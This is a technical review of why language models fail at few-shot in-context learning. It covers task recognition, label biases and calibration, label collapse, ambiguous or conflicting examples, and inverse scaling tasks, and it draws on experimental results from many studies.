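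In the first version of this experiment, when three examples were labeled "a", "b" and "c", the models tended to answer "d", continuing the alphabet instead of doing the intended task. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating each example three times, but larger models still gave more answers outside the intended set. This failure is easier to interpret than a low peak inverse rank because the wrong answer shows which task the model was doing.

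### An instruction or more examples

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies for the unrecognized tasks. One was to add a written instruction before a single example. On a TREC prompt, this raised the peak inverse rank of "question" in the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B from almost 0 to 0.083, meaning the word ranked 12th at best. Adding an instruction also raised average accuracy on these tasks.

Besides identifying the task, the instruction contained the words "questions" and "question", which may have raised the rank of the word being measured. It also listed all six labels, which could explain the increase in accuracy.

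The other remedy was to add examples. Zhao and colleagues argue that this works mainly because a larger set is more likely to include something similar to the query. Their results for Reuters allow a closer look at both remedies:

| Model | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples | Instruction only | Instruction and 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 2.7% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 23.8% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
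| GPT-J | 3.3% | 5.3% | 12.7% | 69.6% | 18.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 24.2% | 50.7% | 26.0% | 39.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 3.3% | 22.0% | 42.2% | 78.7% | 66.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% | 83.6% | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, instruction-tuned | 4.0% | 21.3% | 37.6% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 35.0% |

Most of the errors with one example must come from missing information about the task, the labels or both, rather than from a lack of ability. The instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 4% with one example but 76% with an instruction alone, so it was able to classify the articles.

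If the eight classes were equally common, a model that always repeated the label in its one example would score about 12.5%. All six models scored much lower, so many of their answers were probably not permitted labels. This fits both a failure to recognize the task and a lack of information about the permitted labels, but not the idea that the models simply repeated the example's label.

Similarity does not easily explain the jump from eight to 12 examples. Llama-2-13B went from 11.1% to 83.6%, and four extra examples are unlikely to have supplied a close match for most of the remaining articles. They would not add many new labels either, since with random draws from eight equally common classes, the expected share of classes in the prompt rises only from 66% to 80%. Perhaps the model needed about 12 examples to work out the task or the form of the answer. If so, more examples did help with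 recognition, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' account. Measuring the peak inverse rank at eight and 12 examples would have helped test this, but they do not report it.

Adding one example to the instruction also lowered the accuracy of both instruction-tuned models, from 66% to 48% in the smaller one and from 76% to 35% in the larger one. Assuming the Reuters instruction stated the task, as the TREC one did, the drop probably wasn't caused by a failure to recognize the task. The models may have given the example's label too often.

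### Tests on newer models

The eight models in the main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and have at most 40 billion parameters. Later studies have tested parts of this explanation, but none of those discussed below repeats the peak inverse rank test on TREC and EmoContext.

The pattern for recognized tasks has held up fairly well. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), accuracy on knowledge tasks was 6.6% with no examples, 61.8% with one and 77.6% with three. On translation tasks, it was 8.6%, 43.3% and 68.1%. The first example gave most of the improvement in both cases, but the next two together added 16 points on knowledge tasks and 25 on translation, considerably more than Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest.

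Newer results on TREC look much less like a failure. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B with an instruction and with scoring restricted to valid answers. The model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.8% with one random example per class, and 75.2% with examples that a search program picked for sharing words with the query. If the model had relied almost entirely on similar examples, choosing them deliberately should have helped by more than 1.4 points. But the instruction may have identified the task, and the scoring ruled out invalid answers, so the model could still have had the same trouble as older models if given a single example without an instruction.

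Models do better still with very long prompts. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) reports accuracies of 91% to 96% on TREC. Retrieving 30% of the available examples for each query worked about as well as using all of them, which suggests that a relevant subset provides most of the benefit. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why more examples help, but 30% of a large pool is still many examples and could also be enough to make the task clear.

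Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, provide the closest recent test of copying. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. In one, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The closest example is a word for one big thing, which ends in "-or-um", and the model must write the form of "wug" for many big things. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the example's endings gives "wug-or-um". They measured copying by

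P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

Six of the 17 models had a value of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B mostly copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly applied the definitions. This is evidence against the claim that larger models generally copy more, although these prompts stated the rule outright and Zhao and colleagues' did not.

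Copying also seems to be more of a fallback than the original cause of the errors. Yang and colleagues trained the small model SmolLM2-360M with a penalty for attending to the ending it would otherwise copy. Its attention to that ending fell to nearly zero, but it still never wrote the correct form. Other kinds of training can increase copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found more blind copying in models fine-tuned on prompts with similar examples than in models whose prompts also included contrasting ones.

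Yang and colleagues had more success with TREC itself. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on short exercises, none of them from TREC, that defined a label, term or rule and then asked a question that depended on the definition. On a version of TREC with made-up labels, the model scored 17.6 points higher than one fine-tuned on the exercises' source documents. Its tendency to copy word endings did not change, so a model can get better at using the labels in a prompt and still copy in other tasks.

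## Examples that all carry the same label

A lean toward one label is the main rival to failed task recognition as an explanation for few-shot errors. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, made an early case for it with GPT-3. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind the TREC and EmoContext experiments.)

The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 88.5% on SST-2 when the prompt showed a negative review followed by a positive one, but 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped. Both prompts contain the same information about the task, so missing information cannot explain the drop.

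### Frequent, recent and common labels

One cause was majority-label bias, a tendency to predict whichever label appears most often in the examples. A single example is the extreme case, because it shows only one label. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the example's label.

Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "negative". (In the TREC and Reuters experiments, models leaned toward the first label instead.)

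Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two labels are equally common in the dataset.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) offers an explanation for majority-label bias. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier words, and each label's share depends on how well its example matches the query. Six "positive" labels can therefore receive more total attention than two "negative" ones, even if the negative examples match the query better.

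The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that majority-label bias was weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models, at least with four examples from SST-2. But in *BiasICL* (2025), the rate of positive diagnoses from models that read medical images still rose nearly linearly with the share of positive examples.

### Correcting for the preference with an empty input

These preferences tend to shift the probabilities in the same direction for every query. On one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many bad reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive, but it usually gave good reviews a higher one. With a cutoff of 0.68 instead of 0.5, it would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

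Finding the best cutoff normally requires labeled data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the query with text that has no content:

```
Review: The plot never gets going.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I laughed all the way home.
Sentiment: positive

Review: N/A
Sentiment:
```

Given an empty input, a model with no preference between the two labels would give each a probability of 0.5. On a similar prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 0.618. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for the empty input, as in the simple version that Brown and colleagues used.

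Suppose the empty input gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and a real review gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857
negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are about 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". The review itself lowered the model's probability for "positive" compared with no review at all.

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, including "N/A" and an empty string. Even a string of random letters worked in one test, raising one-example accuracy on SST-2 from 66.5% to 79.3%. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, before and after the correction:

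| Dataset | No examples | 1 example | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 43.9% → 73.9% | 62.1% → 77.1% | 79.1% → 84.3% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0% → 59.7% | 79.3% → 85.3% | 82.3% → 86.9% |
| TREC (question types) | 47.4% → 57.4% | 57.7% → 75.7% | 45.6% → 66.9% |
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 71.6% → 75.8% | 93.3% → 94.7% | 95.6% → 95.3% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 57.8% → 57.8% | 62.9% → 62.8% | 66.2% → 65.5% |

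The paper gives its largest gain as 30.0 points, though accuracy on DBPedia without examples rose by 37.7.

The correction divides by the same numbers for every query, so it cannot add information about any particular query. If accuracy rises well above guessing after the correction, the model must already have been distinguishing the queries, and a label preference was hiding it. On TREC with one example, the correction removed more than 40% of GPT-3's errors, which is evidence against the view that models fail on TREC because they don't recognize the task. However, Zhao and colleagues compared only the permitted labels, so GPT-3 did not have to work out what the labels were. On RTE, the correction did nothing, so the errors probably had another cause, such as lack of ability.

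### When "N/A" is a poor guide

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, later tried the same correction on 279 tasks with ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families. It gave little or no improvement and often made the instruction-tuned models worse.

They also measured how unevenly a model performs across labels:

unevenness = standard deviation of the accuracies for each label / overall accuracy

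A model that classifies 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones correctly has an overall accuracy of 60% if the classes are equal in size, and an unevenness of 30/60, or 0.5. The Llama-2 models had an unevenness of at least 0.6 with two examples or none. It was about 0.4 with eight examples, and more examples barely lowered it. Label preferences probably account for much of this unevenness, but one class can also be harder than another.

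One problem is that "N/A" may not be neutral. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* that the topics of the examples can also shift the answers, even when the labels are balanced. They gave GPT-J two sets of correctly labeled news articles with the same labels in the same order. In the first set, even the articles from other categories related to business, and in the second they leaned toward sports. When asked to classify a video game article that belonged under "technology", GPT-J answered "business" after the first set and "sports" after the second.

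They instead use each example in turn as the query, with the remaining examples as the prompt, and average the resulting label probabilities. They do this with both the original text and a version with its words shuffled. For GPT-J, this raised the average score on 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60, where the score ranges from 0 to 1 and weights every class equally. When they replaced the shuffled texts with "N/A", the score was only 0.49.

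Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, provide the best estimate of how much a better correction can recover. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights, including three diffusion models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They used 20 pairs of label words, some natural for the task and some arbitrary, such as "wet" and "dry" for movie reviews. In 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label pair they examined with eight balanced examples, the model gave the same label to at least 80% of the queries.

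The "N/A" correction repaired 16 of the 45. Guo and Yuan also tried batch calibration, which uses the test queries themselves to estimate the preference:

s(query) = log [P(first label | query) / P(second label | query)]
corrected s = s(query) − average of s over all test queries

The model then gives the first label if the corrected value is above zero. This restored a balance between the labels in all 45 cases, which subtracting the average nearly guarantees. More importantly, it restored accuracy in 36 cases, where the model had distinguished the queries but was too biased toward one label. In the other nine, the corrected values contained no usable information about the query, so something other than label bias had gone wrong. Batch calibration is more useful for diagnosis than in practice, because it needs a whole batch of queries and works best when both labels are about equally common.

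Guo and Yuan also cast doubt on word frequency as a cause. In the 14 collapsed cases where one label was much more frequent than the other, the model collapsed toward the more common word only 7 times. The model's preference before it saw any examples predicted the direction of the collapse better, matching it in 33 of 45 cases.

Some of their collapses may come from a pattern in the prompt rather than a preference for a word. In the main layout the labels alternated, so a model that continued the sequence would give the first label after an even number of examples and the second after an odd number. Llama-3 did something like this with "true" and "false". In prompts with at least ten examples, it answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time after an even number and 28% to 44% after an odd number. Alternation cannot explain every case, because with "circle" and "square" all five models chose "circle"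 almost every time, whatever the order.

### Eight examples labeled "cat"

*In-Context Fixation* also used Liu's dog-and-cat task to test an even simpler pattern, in which every example has the same label. All eight examples in the prompt were labeled "cat", and the query described a dog. Liu compared this with prompts that had balanced labels.

| Base model | All eight labels wrong for the query | Balanced labels |
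|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Three of the models also did sentiment, temperature and size tasks, and scored below 15% on each when all the examples had the same label. Pythia-1B still scored 0% after the number of examples was doubled to 16.

These figures cover only queries whose correct label was missing from the examples. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0% on these queries but 50% on a balanced test. Liu also tried the reverse, with all the examples labeled "dog" and queries about cats, and four Pythia models answered 0% to 10% correctly.

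The tasks were small and hand-made, with only ten test items per class. The balanced scores are also a weak baseline, because half of the models scored barely above 50%. Models from all three families scored 90% to 100% with no examples, so even balanced examples seem to have hurt some of them. The smaller models' scores also varied widely when the same examples were reordered.

The position of an exception also mattered. One correctly labeled dog at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the beginning had no effect. This is extreme recency bias, and it suggests that putting an example with a different label last is an easy precaution.

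Liu argues that the collapse involves more than an ordinary label preference, because the "N/A" correction raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task only from 0% to 60%. He counts the remaining 40 points as error that calibration cannot fix. But Pythia-1B scored only 56% with balanced labels, so the correction restored roughly its normal accuracy. On two other tasks, accuracy rose from 0% to 100% for arithmetic but stayed at 0% for negation, so a simple label preference could explain the collapse on arithmetic but not on negation.

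### Right answers in the middle layers

If label preferences override a right answer the model already has, that answer should be detectable inside the model. Liu looked for it in Llama-3.2-1B, using the logit lens to compare "dog" with "cat" at each of the 16 layers. Around layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked higher for nearly every dog query, even when all eight examples were labeled "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0%.

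Two problems weaken this apparent evidence that later layers override a correct answer. First, accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% with balanced labels, which means much of the drop did not come from the labels being identical. Second, Liu scored only dog queries, and a middle layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input would also score 100% on them. Applying the logit lens to cat queries in the same prompts would show whether the middle layers distinguish the animals.

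Liu then used activation patching to test which layers cause the error. He ran Pythia-1B on a query after eight "cat" labels, but replaced the attention output of three of its 16 layers with that from a prompt with balanced labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced prompt. Averaged over individual queries, this closed 98.4% of the gap. The choice of layers mattered, since the average for all 560 possible sets of three was only 18%.

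Four attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones, were enough to close 87.6% of the gap. But turning off the heads that seemed to promote "cat" most strongly did not restore the right answer, and it made the model perform worse on balanced prompts. These heads seem to promote whatever labels the examples contain, and other parts of the model can apparently take over when they are turned off.

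The patching experiment shows where the examples influence the answer, but not what kind of influence they have. The replaced activations could equally have carried a preference for "cat" or the conclusion that the task was to write "cat" every time. Replacing them with activations from a balanced prompt would restore "dog" in both cases.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had earlier found a similar pattern with consistently wrong labels, such as "sports" for every business article and "business" for every world article. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets. With correct labels, accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer. With wrong labels, it rose similarly at first and then declined. In GPT-J, accuracy under the two conditions diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

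Halawi and colleagues then removed everything after a chosen layer, or only some of the components after it. These are the average accuracies with wrong labels:

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct labels, so removing the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points it had lost. The other two models gained much less. The late layers therefore caused some of the loss, but in most cases the earlier layers did not contain a fully correct answer.

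The researchers also identified attention heads in the model's later layers that copied labels from similar examples. When the query was "beet" and earlier vegetables had the label "sport", one head attended to "sport". Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, while removing five random heads barely helped. Removing the label-copying heads had little effect on prompts with correct labels.

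A general preference for "sport" could not have caused the drop, because Halawi and colleagues balanced the labels and corrected for any fixed bias toward one label before scoring. The heads copied different labels for different queries, as a model also should when the examples give each label a new meaning. On SST-2, predictions from the middle layers were more accurate than guessing when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". The middle layers' accuracy may therefore come from the usual association between praise and the word "positive", which the model has before it takes the examples into account.

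The middle layers do not always contain a clear answer. Guo and Yuan found that in Llama-3, the difference between the two labels stayed near zero until the last few layers. A small difference can still rank the right label first, so this doesn't contradict the other results. But it makes it seem less likely that models generally form a strong answer and then override it.

### Is "always say cat" a reasonable inference?

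Liu presents his results as a problem for the Bayesian account of in-context learning. But he acknowledges that eight identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

How strong depends on what the examples describe. Suppose that four of the eight descriptions are of dogs, and that under either task, each label has a 95% chance of being right. "Always say cat" explains all eight labels, while "name the animal" has to treat four of them as mistakes. The evidence then favors "always say cat" by a factor of

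(0.95 / 0.05)⁴ = 19⁴ ≈ 130,000

If all eight descriptions are of cats, both tasks fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. But a list that drew equally on cats and dogs would have only a one-in-256 chance of containing eight cats, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the list was only about cats.

When every example is labeled "cat", a model may infer that the task is to always answer "cat". That inference is sensible, but if the user wanted the animal named, the model has still failed to recognize the task. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish this failure from a strong bias toward the word "cat", because both lead to the same answer on every query.

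Liu argues against the Bayesian account mainly from his nonsense-label test, in which models gave almost no probability to "dog". He takes this to mean that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. But the low probability is weaker evidence than it looks. In a version of the task with four animals, the correct word received at most 0.2% even with no examples, because a base model can continue the text in many other ways. It still ranked above the other three animals 80% to 95% of the time.

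Another result from the four-animal task contradicts the idea of a complete list. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B gave "dog" an average probability of 0.345 on dog queries, and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.409. Both chose "dog" about 45% of the time. They seem to have inferred that the task was to name the animal and applied that task to a new animal. Pythia-1B chose "dog" only 1% of the time.

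Liu also argues that no Bayesian reasoner would compute the right answer and then discard it. But the theory describes a model's predictions, not the order of its internal steps. A model that fits the theory could easily identify the animal first and then infer from the prompt that the task is not to name it.

The effect of position is a better objection. An example labeled "dog" should be equally strong evidence against "always say cat" wherever it appears, yet it changed every answer when it came at the end of the prompt and none when it came at the beginning. A Bayesian could reply that recent examples deserve more weight because the task may have changed partway through. But recency bias is a simpler explanation, and Zhao and colleagues had already found it in prompts where the labels were not all the same.

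### Instruction-tuned and newer models

Instruction tuning alone did not prevent the collapse. When Liu gave two instruction-tuned models the same bare prompts, identical labels lowered their scores by 52 to 87 points. When he put the prompt into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's usual chat format, the drop was only 18 points. Perhaps the format made the model treat the last description as a question to answer rather than the next line in a list. More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in its chat format did better with identical labels than with balanced ones.

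A single example can also have this effect. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on MNLI, a task of judging how one sentence relates to another. After one example, Phi-4's accuracy dropped sharply and its answers collapsed into a single class.

Examples can also override what the most capable models have learned, although the evidence involves false rules, not repeated labels. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts that use several consistent examples to teach a false rule in subjects such as physics or history, then ask a question whose true answer differs from the one the rule gives. Among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, 55.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were true, compared with only 13.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

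For the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised this rate by an average of 29.8 points, while removing the written statement of the false rule raised it by only 7.5. The models could therefore often produce the right answer but gave the wrong one because of the examples. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the late layers of Qwen3-4B, but resetting the 50 neurons they most suspected shifted the model only slightly toward the true answer. The prompts also never tell the model to ignore the rule and only hint that it is, for instance, someone's personal theory. A model that applies the rule may therefore have interpreted the examples correctly but misjudged whether the user wanted the theory's answer or the true one.

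## Examples that fit two different tasks

Eight pictures of cats labeled "cat" fit both "name the animal" and "always write cat". Examples with varied, correct labels can leave the same kind of doubt. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, give a case with a single example:

```
Input: The coffee is too hot.
Output: The, too, hot
```

An example can fit two tasks equally well, such as listing the words that contain a T and listing the words with three letters. The tasks give different answers for "The cat sat quietly", because only the first would include "quietly".

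A recent base model had similar trouble with an ambiguous Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the model gave the number of eggs with no examples. After one example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two short question-and-answer pairs, it gave the incubation time. The Pushkin example may have led the model to answer with a date, though a single question is weak evidence.

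Ambiguity can also come from the choice of items. In "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the answer is both the missile's producer and its country. Experiments in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts containing such pairs with prompts that used clearer ones, such as "Gmail: Google". The intended task was to name the producer. The ambiguous pairs weakened the model's internal signals for that task and triggered those for naming the country.

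### A winning bet that was a mistake

The best-known case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe its 11 winning tasks. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. By the intended standard, the decision was right if the bet's expected value was above zero:

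expected value = chance of winning × amount won − chance of losing × amount lost

Each prompt has ten solved bets followed by the query. The table shows two of the solved bets and the query from a sample prompt, with amounts in dollars.

| | Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing 900, 9% chance of earning 5 | 0.09 × 5 − 0.91 × 900 = −818.55 | Lost 900 | No |
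| Example | 30% chance of losing 5, 70% chance of earning 250 | 0.70 × 250 − 0.30 × 5 = 173.50 | Earned 250 | Yes |
| Query | 94% chance of losing 50, 6% chance of earning 5 | 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70 | Earned 5 | No |

In all ten examples, the bettor won if the expected value was positive and lost if it was negative. "Answer yes if the bettor won" therefore fits the examples as well as the intended rule does. The two rules give opposite answers on every query, so a model that always answers by the outcome scores 0%, while one that guesses scores about 50%.

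Small models scored close to 50%. As models grew, accuracy fell, and it dropped below the level of guessing once training used around 10²² arithmetic operations. OpenAI saw the same decline across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar reversal in Google's PaLM models. They also tried adding one solved prompt, meaning a complete set of ten bets plus an eleventh with its correct answer.

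| Prompt | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| With a random solved prompt | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| With a fixed solved prompt | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| With a fixed solved prompt and its reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

The first three rows use restricted scoring, so every wrong answer matches the outcome rule. On the standard prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the outcome 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can follow neither rule, medium-sized ones can follow the outcome, and the largest can ignore it and judge the bet. They call this explanation speculative. If it is right, lack of ability is part of the problem, because a model that can tell who won but cannot judge the bet can only follow the outcome rule.

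The solved prompt helps separate ambiguity from other causes. In its eleventh bet, the outcome and the expected value disagree, so the correct answer is evidence against the outcome rule. Suppose each label has a 95% chance of matching the correct rule's prediction. The 20 bets on which the rules agree favor neither, and the one on which they disagree favors expected value by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Yet the random solved prompt raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy by only 1.3 points, so missing evidence was not that model's main problem. The 62-billion-weight model gained almost 18 points, which suggests that ambiguity had caused some of its errors.

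Adding the reasoning raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.3% to 90.8%, so it could judge most of the bets correctly. Written reasoning can both reveal the intended rule and give the model room to calculate, and these results do not separate the two effects. McKenzie and colleagues found that more solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy for Anthropic's models at every size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones.

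Repetitive Algebra, another of the winning tasks, looks similar but is not really ambiguous. Nine equations have the answer 39, a tenth has the answer 35, and the query's answer is 39 again. "Always write 39" and "repeat the previous answer" both fail on the tenth equation, so of these three rules, only solving the equations fits every example. In the sample prompt, the query repeats the ninth equation with a different letter. Larger models in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic series still did worse, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a strong recency bias. PaLM improved steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%.

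Both tasks had become easy for leading models by July 2025. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave them to reasoning models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. Most scored close to perfect, and the length of their reasoning made little difference.

### Whose mistake is it?

If a model sees only the ten bets and their labels, it isn't making a mistake by judging each bet by its outcome. But the prompt also includes the question of whether the bettor made "the right decision", and people who checked a sample of the items agreed with the official answer every time. The ordinary meaning of that question is therefore strong evidence of the intended task, and a model should take it into account because the examples alone don't settle which task is meant.

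The probabilities in the question are a less decisive clue. They favor expected value, since they would be unnecessary if only the outcome mattered. But the question also gives the outcome, which would be unnecessary if only expected value mattered.

Tamkin and colleagues built their benchmark to control how much of the task the prompt reveals. Every sentence has two features that could determine its label, such as whether it mentions a human and whether the location is indoors. A prompt could look like this:

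```
The researcher is in the museum.
> X
The bear is in the meadow.
> Y
The bear is in the museum.
>
```

The examples fit two rules, since the label could depend on either the location or the subject. The answer is X if it depends on the location and Y if it depends on the subject. The benchmark has six such features in three pairs. The other four features are religious leaders, the gender of a pronoun, proper nouns and negation.

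An instruction that named the feature removed the ambiguity. With that instruction and two examples, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and two instruction-tuned OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. The other models, including the largest GPT-3, did relatively poorly, and an ambiguous prompt could not explain their errors.

People also scored 100% on the negation task when the instruction did not name the feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the word "not" stands out to people but not to the models. The two examples still fit two rules, so people succeeded because their usual preference happened to match the intended rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) covers the same kind of preference in language models, namely which feature they use when the examples fit more than one.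 In Bayesian terms, such a preference is part of the prior. A user whose preferences match the model's may never notice that a prompt is ambiguous.

### Enough examples to tell

Tamkin and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to 20. If the two features vary independently, like two coin tosses, each example after the first has a 50% chance of ruling out one feature. The chance that both still fit after n examples is

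P(still ambiguous) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

or one in 16 after five examples and one in 512 after ten. Errors after ten or more examples are therefore very unlikely to come from ambiguity. All the models did considerably worse than an ideal reasoner that answers perfectly once the examples settle the task and guesses until then. They must have missed evidence in the prompt or had trouble detecting the features.

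The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people in the study. People did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a base model with 178 billion parameters, and Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. Curie also beat the largest GPT-3, so size alone did not help. The comparison with people needs some caution because each participant labeled 20 similar sentences in a row and may have become tired or distracted.

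To test whether practice with ambiguity helps, Tamkin and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 further on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The retrained model matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. A control version trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve at all, so practice with the format was not enough. The extra training probably taught the model to look for examples that separate the two features. It did not cover the test features, so the original GPT-3 must already have been able to detect them to some extent without using that ability well.

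*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compares examples that fit several plausible rules with examples that point strongly to one. Prompts in both conditions contain two, four or eight examples and use the same layout and kinds of queries. On both tasks tested, models with 30 and 235 billion weights were more accurate when the examples pointed to one rule, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. This is consistent with the capital-city calculation, in which examples that fit both tasks do not help identify the intended one, however many there are.

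Longer reasoning cannot supply information that the examples lack. Gema and colleagues asked reasoning models to predict students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Without examples, several models gave too much weight to sleep and stress as they reasoned for longer, and adding examples largely corrected this. In another version, students who studied more got better grades overall but worse grades within each group. The typical prediction error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples and the query came from the same group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from different groups. Both errors stayed about the same as reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words).

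That second failure is largely unavoidable, because examples from one group do not show the typical grades in another. A model could still recognize that its evidence comes from the wrong group and lower its confidence, but a measure of prediction error alone would not reward it for doing so.

### One wrong example among eight

Examples that conflict with each other raise a different problem. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when one example follows a wrong rule and the rest follow the right one. In one task, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, as in this prompt:

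```
7 ? 2 = 9
5 ? 3 = 8
6 ? 2 = 12
4 ? 1 = 5
8 ? 3 =
```

In one task, three examples fit addition and one fits multiplication, so the best answer is the sum, 11, rather than the product, 24. The other task uses invented words for ordinary things, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without examples, models can only guess at either task, so they cannot rely on what they learned in training.

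One wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58. The four models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The loss persisted with eight examples, when seven correct ones outnumbered the wrong one. On the same 95% assumption as for the bets, those eight favor the true rule by

(0.95 / 0.05)⁷⁻¹ = 19⁶ ≈ 47 million to 1

The prompt therefore leaves almost no doubt about the intended rule, so these errors are much harder to excuse than errors on an ambiguous prompt.

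In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, so these errors were not simply random. The position of the wrong example also mattered. Checking a small set of examples for mistakes may therefore be more useful than adding new ones.

### Asking the model to state the rule

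Researchers can find out which task a model has inferred by asking it to describe the task. Honovich and colleagues showed models five examples of a task, said that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asked for the instruction. They then gave InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, only that instruction and measured how well it did the task.

Instructions written by InstructGPT scored 43.6 on average across 24 tasks, compared with 66.4 for those written by people and 6.5 for those written by the original GPT-3. On all but one task, at least four out of five people wrote a correct description, so five examples were usually enough to resolve the ambiguity in these tasks, though more complicated ones might need more.

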